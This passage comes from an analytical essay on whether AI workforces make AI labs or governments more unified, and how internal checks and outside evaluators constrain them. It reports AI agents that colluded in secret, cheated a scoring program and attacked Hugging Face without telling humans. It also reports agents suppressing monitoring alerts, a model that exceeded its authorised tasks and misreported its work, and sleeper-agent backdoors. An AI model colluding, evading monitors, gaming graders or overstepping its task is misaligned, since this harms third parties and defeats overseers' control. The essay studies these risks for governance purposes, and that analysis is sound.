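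Security would probably gain most. In the earlier example, 1,000 people with access to the weights had a 37 per cent chance of keeping them secret. If 20 equally reliable people and an AI model can do the same work, the chance that none of the people leaks the weights is about 98 per cent. But the model could also have a flaw that would make it give away secrets, and every copy would have that flaw because the copies share the same training. If the chance of such a flaw is 5 per cent, the overall chance of no leak is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 per cent.

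### Loyal to whom?

People who want to seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, argues that this obstacle may disappear if AI can do those jobs. Replacing staff with AI would also help a leader who only wanted to enforce a slowdown.

The paper describes two ways AI workers could end up serving one person. With singular loyalty, an institution openly deploys AI that obeys its head. A president might replace part of the army with systems that follow only his orders. With secret loyalty, somebody builds an AI system that appears to serve the institution but really serves its builder. A lab executive could do this to a model that the armed forces later adopt, and if that model helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The paper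 also warns that a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

Singular loyalty would bring a leader close to strong unity, because every worker would have one person's goals. Secret loyalty would divide the leader, but the lab would seem perfectly obedient until the hidden faction had a reason to act. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some evidence that this is possible. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024, and ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers put the behaviour there deliberately, so the experiment shows that an insider could hide a loyalty but isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

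AI workers need not be obedient, either. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders audit them for secret loyalties. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic. A lab staffed by such a model would have given its workforce a kind of veto. How much an AI workforce unifies its leader therefore depends partly on what its developers want it to refuse.

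### A company of copies

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how unified copied minds might become. These minds are brain emulations, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

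In the method Shulman described, the leader saves a copy of an emulation and tests its loyalty exhaustively, using staged situations and direct observation of the software. If it passes, the leader makes as many copies as there are jobs. After a short period of work, the leader replaces each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, before its experiences can change its values. Shulman thought a leader could use this method to staff a bureaucracy, a police force and an army that all wanted the same things, with perhaps one official for every resident. He expected it to make a singleton easier to form, whether a liberal democracy or a permanent tyranny.

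In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the idea to intelligent software in general. Today's AI models already have some of the features he described. Every copy of a model starts from the same weights, and a lab can run thousands of tests on the model before deploying it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel updated the argument in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025). He thinks people focus too much on how clever a single model will be and too little on the consequences of its being digital, which lets a firm copy, merge and scale its workers. In his fully automated firm, the managers are AIs too. Google's Sundar Pichai cannot supervise every team, but copies of an AI version of him could replace the middle managers, review every piece of code and set the strategy for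 every product.

Replacing staff with AI would prevent many of the delays in passing reports up and orders down. In September 1962, a report of a missile in Cuba took nine days to reach CIA headquarters, while copies of one AI manager could read each other's reports within seconds. A department head could not delay an order it disliked, because it would be a copy of the AI that gave the order.

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, objecting mainly that shared values are hard to maintain and not enough for good coordination. Both evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups, such as teams, and much less in large ones, such as nations. If the parts of a big system adapt to different circumstances, their values may also change, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of effort.

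Hanson also pointed out a drawback of using only short-lived copies of one mind. Copies that learn different jobs may be impossible to merge, and the mind that is best on average across jobs may be worse at each job than a specialist. A lab that replaced its AI workers every evening would lose whatever they had learned that day. If it passed their notes on to the next copies, those copies would start from different notes and no longer be identical.

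An AI copy given a longer job has more time to drift away from its original aims. If, for illustration, each hour of work gave a copy a 0.1 per cent chance of drifting, the chance would be about 0.8 per cent over eight hours and 63 per cent over 1,000 hours. Copies that work for only eight hours are suited to checking paperwork, but running a research programme may need copies that work for much longer.

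Hanson conceded that copies trained for the same work would find it somewhat easier to share values and coordinate. He saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation. A single lab is much smaller than a civilisation, so his objection to Shulman is weaker for a lab than for a state.

### The Hugging Face incident

Even if copies of an AI stay alike, they may be loyal to each other rather than to their employer. The principal-agent problem between a leader and its staff then becomes the problem of alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The leader still cannot fully observe what its workers know or do. It can no longer threaten to dismiss them, but it can retrain them if it notices that something is wrong.

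The best evidence about large groups of AI workers comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on computer security tasks. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and examined a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

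The agents did not follow OpenAI. In their reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and they sometimes raised ethical doubts. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that declined to take part and another that limited what it did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none in which one tried to.

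The agents largely followed one another. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results would help the rest. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, but agreed after others urged it to make the sacrifice. This looks much like Shulman's superorganism, except that the agents were not serving the leader's aims.

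The coordinator's history also bears on Shulman's remedy for drift. The coordinator was a fresh copy, but it had taken over the task and notes of an earlier agent that was running out of budget, and it continued that agent's project. Replacing workers with fresh copies will not keep the workforce loyal if the copies inherit the previous workers' plans.

How much of this was loyalty is harder to say. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the investigators had an AI model list the apparent reasons, and an agent could have several:

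| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about, or access to, the program that scored their work | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Almost all of these agents therefore stood to gain on their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping the others. They may have worked together mainly because they had the same problem. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, so many agents had the same reason to look for a way to cheat. Human staff given an impossible target and a bonus for reaching it might also cooperate against head office.

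The agents sometimes ignored each other's requests to hold off, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step before going ahead. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action nobody wanted. These failures support Hanson's point that workers with the same aims can still coordinate badly.

The case has other limits as evidence. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the board. About 95 per cent of those involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain much of what they did. The investigators also relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that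 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

Even with these reservations, the incident is evidence against assuming that AI staff will be obedient because they have no careers or families. Hundreds of them formed a faction within a few days, and none of them told a human manager.

### Do copies make the same mistakes?

A different possibility is that AI workers will be too erratic to be loyal to anyone. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues working with Anthropic, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

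error = bias² + variance

The paper defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is how widely its answers scatter around their average. The rest of the error comes from bias, which is how far that average lies from the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an incoherence of 0, because all its error is bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has an incoherence of 1, because its average is right and all its error is variance.

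The researchers tested 2025 reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on scientific questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned, the more of its error came from inconsistency. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models and sometimes less. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

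For a leader, this would mean that two copies with the same instructions might act differently without either being disloyal. The leader could fairly easily reduce such errors by having several copies vote. If each copy makes the right decision 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five copies will be right 94 per cent of the time. But if training has left every copy with the same mistaken view of what its employer wants, voting won't correct that bias.

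Incoherence is also measured as a share of the error, so a model can become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes overall. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The Hugging Face agents sustained joint projects for days, which suggests that variation in individual answers does not stop a group of agents from pursuing a goal. Still, *The Hot Mess of AI* gives some reason to doubt that every copy of an AI manager would make the hardest management decisions the same way.

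### One AI, two principals

Even if alignment works and the AI does exactly what its principals want, the principals may disagree with each other. Two founders of one lab, or two governments that have merged their AI projects, would still have to agree on instructions for a system that acts for both.

In one standard answer, from the economist John Harsanyi, the agent gives each principal a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum of what they want. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that this is not generally the best agreement when the principals have different beliefs. A best agreement here is one that cannot be improved for one principal, in that principal's own judgment, without making it worse for the other.

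In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot simply splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives everything to Alice when the cake is red and everything to Bob when it is green, each expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

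Both prefer the second rule, although it will leave one of them with nothing. They have in effect made a bet, and no fixed pair of weights would give them both 27.

The general result is that the agent should judge each option for each principal using that principal's own beliefs. It should also multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal had given to what has since happened, so those who predict better gain influence.

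This could shift power in a lab without a vote. Suppose the head of safety and the commercial head begin with equal weight. The head of safety thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious incident in any month, and the commercial head thinks it is 10 per cent.

| What has happened | Probability she gave it | Probability he gave it | Her share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 | 50% |
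| Three months without an incident | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 15% |
| An incident in the fourth month | 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625 | 0.729 × 0.1 = 0.0729 | 46% |

After three quiet months, the AI acts mostly for the commercial head, but one incident then almost restores the balance. Neither party has changed goals, and the AI is only following their agreement. An outsider who watched the lab speed up and then slow down might think the two were fighting over policy.

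If the danger is rare, the weights change more slowly, perhaps too late. Suppose she puts the monthly chance of a disaster at 2 per cent and he at 0.1 per cent. After a year without a disaster, she has 44 per cent of the weight. A disaster the following month would raise this to 94 per cent, but she would have wanted that influence before the disaster happened.

Critch and Russell hoped that such agreements would make rivals more willing to share an AI system and less likely to race. That helps the case for a single leader, since two governments that disagree about the future can each expect to benefit from a merger, although they cannot both be right. Critch and Russell note that the arrangement works only if the principals still uphold it after events have settled their bets. A head of safety with 15 per cent of the weight has good reason to reopen the agreement, much as a lab has reason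 to drop a promise once it has had the benefits.

The theorem assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and has stopped trying to change it. It also leaves out any control the principals keep over the AI afterwards, which Critch and Russell call a separate problem. If the principals came to hold the same beliefs, the weights would stay fixed and Harsanyi's answer would be right again. An AI that both trusted might bring that about by giving them better evidence. For a leader whose factions disagree only about facts, this may be the most useful thing AI could do.

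### From assistants to managers

In 2026 the leading labs were still mostly using AI to assist their staff. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the intern completed successfully. There is little outside evidence. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected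 both results.

At this stage AI makes a leader only slightly more unified. Suppose AI can do a share *a* of a lab's work alone and a share *f* of the staff walks out. The share of the work that still gets done is

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)

If nine in ten people leave a lab that doesn't use AI, 10 per cent of the work continues. If Claude can do 26 per cent of the work without them (*a* = 0.26), 33 per cent continues. That estimate is generous, because Claude leads this work under supervision, and leading work under supervision is not the same as doing it alone. A board facing such a walkout would probably still give in. AI assistants also help every faction equally. They can write both the safety team's evaluations and the sales team's launch plan.

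Once AI replaces most staff, a threat to resign loses most of its force. If *a* is 0.9, the same walkout leaves 91 per cent of the work going. Orders should also get further down the organisation intact, provided the AI workers are aligned. The humans who remain would be division heads, the people who allocate chips, and those who train and instruct the models. There would be fewer of them to disagree, but each could do more alone. A manager who wanted to continue a banned project would need only computing power, not the help of 50 engineers, so control of the chips would matter more to unity than control of hiring.

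A single chief executive could keep that control, but a government would find it harder if several agencies had their own budgets and AI. If the Air Force and the Navy had used AI planners in the 1950s, those planners would probably have asked for overlapping weapons, as the human planners did, because each commander wanted his own. AI clerks at the Commerce Department would not have made Howard Lutnick act faster against Megaspeed if he was the one causing the delay.

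Replacing the managers as well would remove this layer of rivalry, if one AI system ran every division and did not treat the divisions as competitors. But the people at the top would then depend on that system for nearly everything they knew. When Kennedy doubted the Air Force's estimate of a surgical strike, he could call in different experts. If a board's test results, legal advice and forecasts all came from copies of one model, it might ask a second copy and get the same error. The board could keep a rival model for second opinions, but it would lose some of the unity it had gained.

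A leader that had replaced its staff with AI could start or end a three-month slowdown within minutes, since one instruction would reach every training run. Human staff make a decision harder to reverse because they rearrange budgets and move to other projects to carry it out, and they object if the boss changes his mind. AI workers would make the leader better at carrying out its latest decision, but whether it kept to the slowdown for three months would depend almost entirely on the few people, or the AI system, still able to change that decision.

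## Is a more unified leader a safer one?

A leader unified enough to start a slowdown within minutes could launch a dangerous model just as fast. An internal check, meaning a person, body or rule that can stop, delay or expose a decision, may catch a mistake but may also hold up an urgent shutdown. Whether unity is safer therefore depends on whether an unchecked mistake or a delayed shutdown would do more harm.

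### Two reviewers

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) start from the fact that reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a second reviewer can still approve a project that the first rejected.

Suppose a lab has two reviewers who judge independently, and each approves 80 per cent of safe releases and 30 per cent of dangerous ones.

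| Who has to approve | Safe releases that go out | Dangerous releases that go out |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 80% | 30% |
| Both reviewers | 0.8² = 64% | 0.3² = 9% |
| Either reviewer | 1 − 0.2² = 96% | 1 − 0.7² = 51% |

Compared with one reviewer, requiring both costs the lab 16 in every 100 safe releases and stops 21 in every 100 dangerous ones. Let *a* be the share of proposed releases that are safe, *G* the benefit of a safe release and *L* the harm from a dangerous one. The second approval is worth having if

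0.21 × (1 − *a*) × *L* > 0.16 × *a* × *G*

If nine in ten proposed releases are safe, *L* has to be about seven times *G*. A model that might help somebody make a biological weapon easily meets that condition, but a new chatbot button does not, so the lab would do better to let either reviewer approve the button.

Adding a third reviewer and requiring any two of the three to agree can reduce both errors compared with using one reviewer. Under this rule, 90 per cent of safe releases and 22 per cent of dangerous ones go out. Reviews also take time and money, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, took both into account in working out how large a committee should be and how many members should have to agree.

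### When anyone can launch

The last row of the table describes a divided leader in which either of two divisions can launch a model without the other. It also describes a world with two labs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this arrangement is a problem even if everyone involved cares only about the common good. When any one of several people can take a step that affects them all, and each acts on their own judgment, someone takes the step more often than is best. The person who acts tends to be the one who has underestimated the harm.

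If five labs each rely on one reviewer, the chance that at least one launches a given kind of dangerous model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If every lab requires two approvals, the chance falls to 1 − 0.91⁵, or 38 per cent. For a single leader, it is 30 per cent with one reviewer, slightly lower than for five labs with two, and 9 per cent if two must approve. These figures exaggerate the gap, because real labs learn from each other's tests and their errors are not independent. Still, this is one of the better arguments for a single leader, though it works only if the leader's divisions lose the power to launch by themselves.

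Bostrom and his co-authors recommended a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give some weight to the others' views rather than simply act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, stresses their concession that the historical record does not support the principle. A researcher who reveals a danger that colleagues want to hide is also acting unilaterally, and the public may welcome it.

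The curse also applies to blocking releases. If any of five bodies can block a release, and each independently blocks a safe one by mistake 20 per cent of the time, only 33 per cent of safe releases (0.8⁵) go out, along with almost no dangerous ones. But a lab that had to shelve two-thirds of its safe models would soon look for a way to remove some of the vetoes.

### A veto over pausing

The same two reviewers are much less useful if both must agree before the lab can stop something. Suppose a training run has become dangerous. Each reviewer recognises this 70 per cent of the time, so both do 49 per cent of the time, and the run continues in the other 51 per cent. This is the same as the chance that a dangerous release is approved when either reviewer can approve it alone.

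A veto therefore makes a leader more cautious only if it blocks the risky step. In the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the default was to continue testing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. If continuing had required someone's approval, that person would at least have had to ask what was happening.

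### The case for unity

Alexander Hamilton made the classic case for a single executive in Federalist 70, one of the essays he and others wrote in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed US constitution. He thought one person would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than a group would.

The most obvious advantage of a unified AI leader is speed. On 20 September 2026 an agent that OpenAI was training offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. A capable agent can do a lot in that time, and this one would probably have had longer if three departments had needed to vote on stopping the run.

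Secrecy also helps in some emergencies. If a lab's model finds a serious flaw in widely used software, the lab should tell the software's maker before criminals hear about it, and each additional person who must approve the warning adds to the risk of a leak.

Hamilton also argued that having several executives makes it harder to assign blame, because it tends "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If three bodies sign off on a disastrous release, each can say it relied on the other two. Krasner made much the same complaint about Allison's account of government as bargaining.

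All this assumes that somebody at the top knows there is an emergency. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A more powerful chief executive could not have stopped the agents, because he would not have known about the attack.

### The case for checks

In Federalist 51, from the same series, James Madison argued that a government must be able to control the people it governs and must also control itself. He did not trust written limits to do this, so he wanted each office to have the power to resist the others and a holder with a personal reason to use it. In his words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". By this standard, a safety committee is a poor check if its members would lose money or friends by stopping a launch, whatever its rules say.

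A leader with no close rival needs such checks more than an ordinary company does. Most people behave tolerably well partly because they depend on others, who can refuse to work with them or buy from them. Someone in charge of a dominant AI project would depend on very few people, and the job would attract people who want power. Everyone else would live at that person's mercy, which is bad even under a kind ruler. As Forethought warns, the project could also later drop any internal checks it had adopted.

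Centralising decisions also makes it more important to choose the right person. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people appoint them, because each good or bad chooser then affects many appointments. This fits the finding that a leader's death changes economic growth more in autocracies than in democracies.

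### When safeguards cause accidents

Checks can create new dangers when they fail. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons and found that safeguards had contributed to some of the dangers. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber in the air near its base at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed the early-warning radar there if headquarters lost contact with it. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the radar or a bomb had exploded, headquarters might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber and concluded that an attack had begun.

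In a 2004 article Sagan described three ways in which adding safeguards can backfire. The first is that the safeguards may share a weakness. In the example of the two reviewers, if the second copies the first reviewer's decision half of the time, the pair approve 19.5 per cent of dangerous releases instead of 9 per cent. The second is that people may take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the problem. If each reviewer becomes careless enough to approve 55 per cent of dangerous releases, the pair approve 0.55², or about 30 per cent, which is no better than one careful reviewer. The third is that people who feel well protected take bigger risks.

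AI monitoring is especially vulnerable to the first problem, because one AI system often checks another. California's attorney general alleges, citing the company's own report, that agents inside OpenAI were able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. In October two outside researchers who spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses in it, according to METR. We can't assume that three monitors are three times as good as one, though this doesn't mean the lab would be safer without any.

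### OpenAI holds back a model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without asking and was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint adds that OpenAI also wanted models that persist when a task gets hard, so it faced a trade-off.

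So a lab in a close race did give up a planned launch. The decision is weaker evidence that the safety staff can overrule the commercial staff, because customers do not want a tool that lies about its work, so the sales team may also have wanted to hold it back. The bar is also OpenAI's own, and its managers can lower it.

Outsiders without the power to stop a release have had less effect. In April the UK's AI Security Institute could not run the tests needed to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

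### A committee with the power to stop releases

OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general allows its board's safety committee to stop a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted.

Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. The agreement gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had added two new directors, but both also sit on the company's board and run businesses that are OpenAI customers. There is no public information on whether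 anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI cannot abolish the committee's powers on its own, but a committee without staff or independent members will rarely find a reason to use them.

The rules the committee relies on are also now split between two documents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company will stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law. OpenAI can face a legal penalty for breaking this second framework, but the commitment to stop development appears only in the first, which managers can rewrite. The Preparedness Framework was also supposed to set out safeguards for critical models before any existed, but OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as critical in September without having updated the framework.

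### Evaluators inside the labs

In September, Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since acted rather differently from each other.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun working inside the company, with desks, company equipment and access to most internal tools. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can redact material in a few narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may tell the public if it thinks the redactions go too far. No other evaluator has these terms. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that organisations in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish. Tom's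 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI | OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
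| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this falls well short of Altman's promise. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but the agreements' terms support its argument. For example, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the work but notes that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. ITPro's *OpenAI pens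 AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connects the agreements to the White House accord. That accord calls for less than Altman did.

The freedom to publish matters because evaluators sometimes find against a lab, and readers can trust a favourable report more if the evaluator was free to write an unfavourable one. In May, METR (2026) wrote that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. A month later, OpenAI's communications and legal staff required approval of METR's (2026) post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol.

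Even a free evaluator can miss things. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers say that test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere, and that the problem gets worse with groups of agents. Evaluators also cannot halt anything, and either lab can decline to renew their access. They can make such a refusal embarrassing, but only if people are paying attention.

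### Auditors, refusals and a lawsuit

Nobody outside OpenAI is checking whether it keeps its own safety rules, but the company could give that job to an internal auditor. In a bank, internal auditors test whether other departments follow the rules, and they report to a committee of the board so that managers cannot hide the results. AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that AI labs need internal auditors too, partly to inform the board accurately about risks and partly to give staff somewhere to take their concerns. This arrangement protects against managers who hide problems, but it does little if the board itself wants to press ahead, because the board can dismiss the auditor.

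The AI models can provide a different sort of check. If a model refuses to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, every copy of it refuses. The refusal has no downside in an ordinary emergency, because it doesn't affect an order to shut down. But whoever trains the next version can remove it, so it protects better against a general or a manager who uses the model than against the few people who control its training.

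California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack, a check that the company cannot remove. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is meant to oversee the company, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. No court has ruled on the claims. The suit may deter another accident, but it came four months after the attack, too late to interrupt it.

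| Check | What it can do | Who can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own release standard | Hold back a model | OpenAI's managers |
| Board safety committee | Delay or stop a release | OpenAI with two attorneys general; OpenAI alone can leave it short of staff |
| Embedded evaluators | Investigate and publish | The lab that lets them in |
| Internal audit | Tell the board what managers missed | The board |
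| Trained refusals | Withhold the model's help | Whoever trains the next version |
| California's lawsuit | Force changes, if the state wins | The attorney general or the courts |

The checks that work fastest are mostly the ones the company can remove by itself.

### One to launch, several to halt

A leader can keep much of the speed of a single executive and still have checks, because starting and stopping work can follow different rules. One person could run the organisation and be the only one able to launch a model or begin a large training run, while several other bodies could each order a halt. In an emergency, whoever noticed the danger first could order it. Toyota's factories use a version of this. Any worker can pull a cord to report a fault, and the line stops unless a team leader fixes the fault before the work reaches a set point.

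The halts could start short to avoid shelving too many good models. Suppose the executive and two halting bodies all judge as well as the reviewers did earlier. Either body can stop a launch for two weeks, but only both together can stop it for good. Dangerous releases then get through 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) of the time, or 15 per cent, half the rate for the executive alone. Safe releases get through 77 per cent of the time instead of 80. About a third of the safe models the executive approves would be delayed two weeks because one body was wrong, but a two-week halt might also turn up evidence that changes someone's mind about a dangerous model.

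The design also helps a slowdown last. If the executive alone can end a 13-week pause, and has a 10 per cent chance each week of losing patience and doing so, the chance that he ends it early is 1 − 0.9¹³, or 75 per cent. If he and both bodies must lose patience in the same week, each independently and with the same weekly chance, it is about 1 per cent. The real figure would be higher, because a rival's launch would put pressure on all three at once. The design would still give a leader the weak unity that a slowdown needs.

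The halting bodies should not be able to stop everything. A lab that finds a security hole should not have to wait two weeks to fix it, and turning off a model that hospitals rely on may do more harm than leaving it on. The bodies also need protection from the executive they are supposed to stop. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

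Fixed terms, separate budgets and members chosen by somebody outside the leader would make such a dismissal harder. The bodies would also need their own means of cutting off the chips, as in MacAskill's proposal for kill switches, or the executive could ignore them. But a spy could steal any extra switch, or a disgruntled official could misuse it, so a leader would want enough switches that somebody alarmed can always reach one, but few enough to guard.
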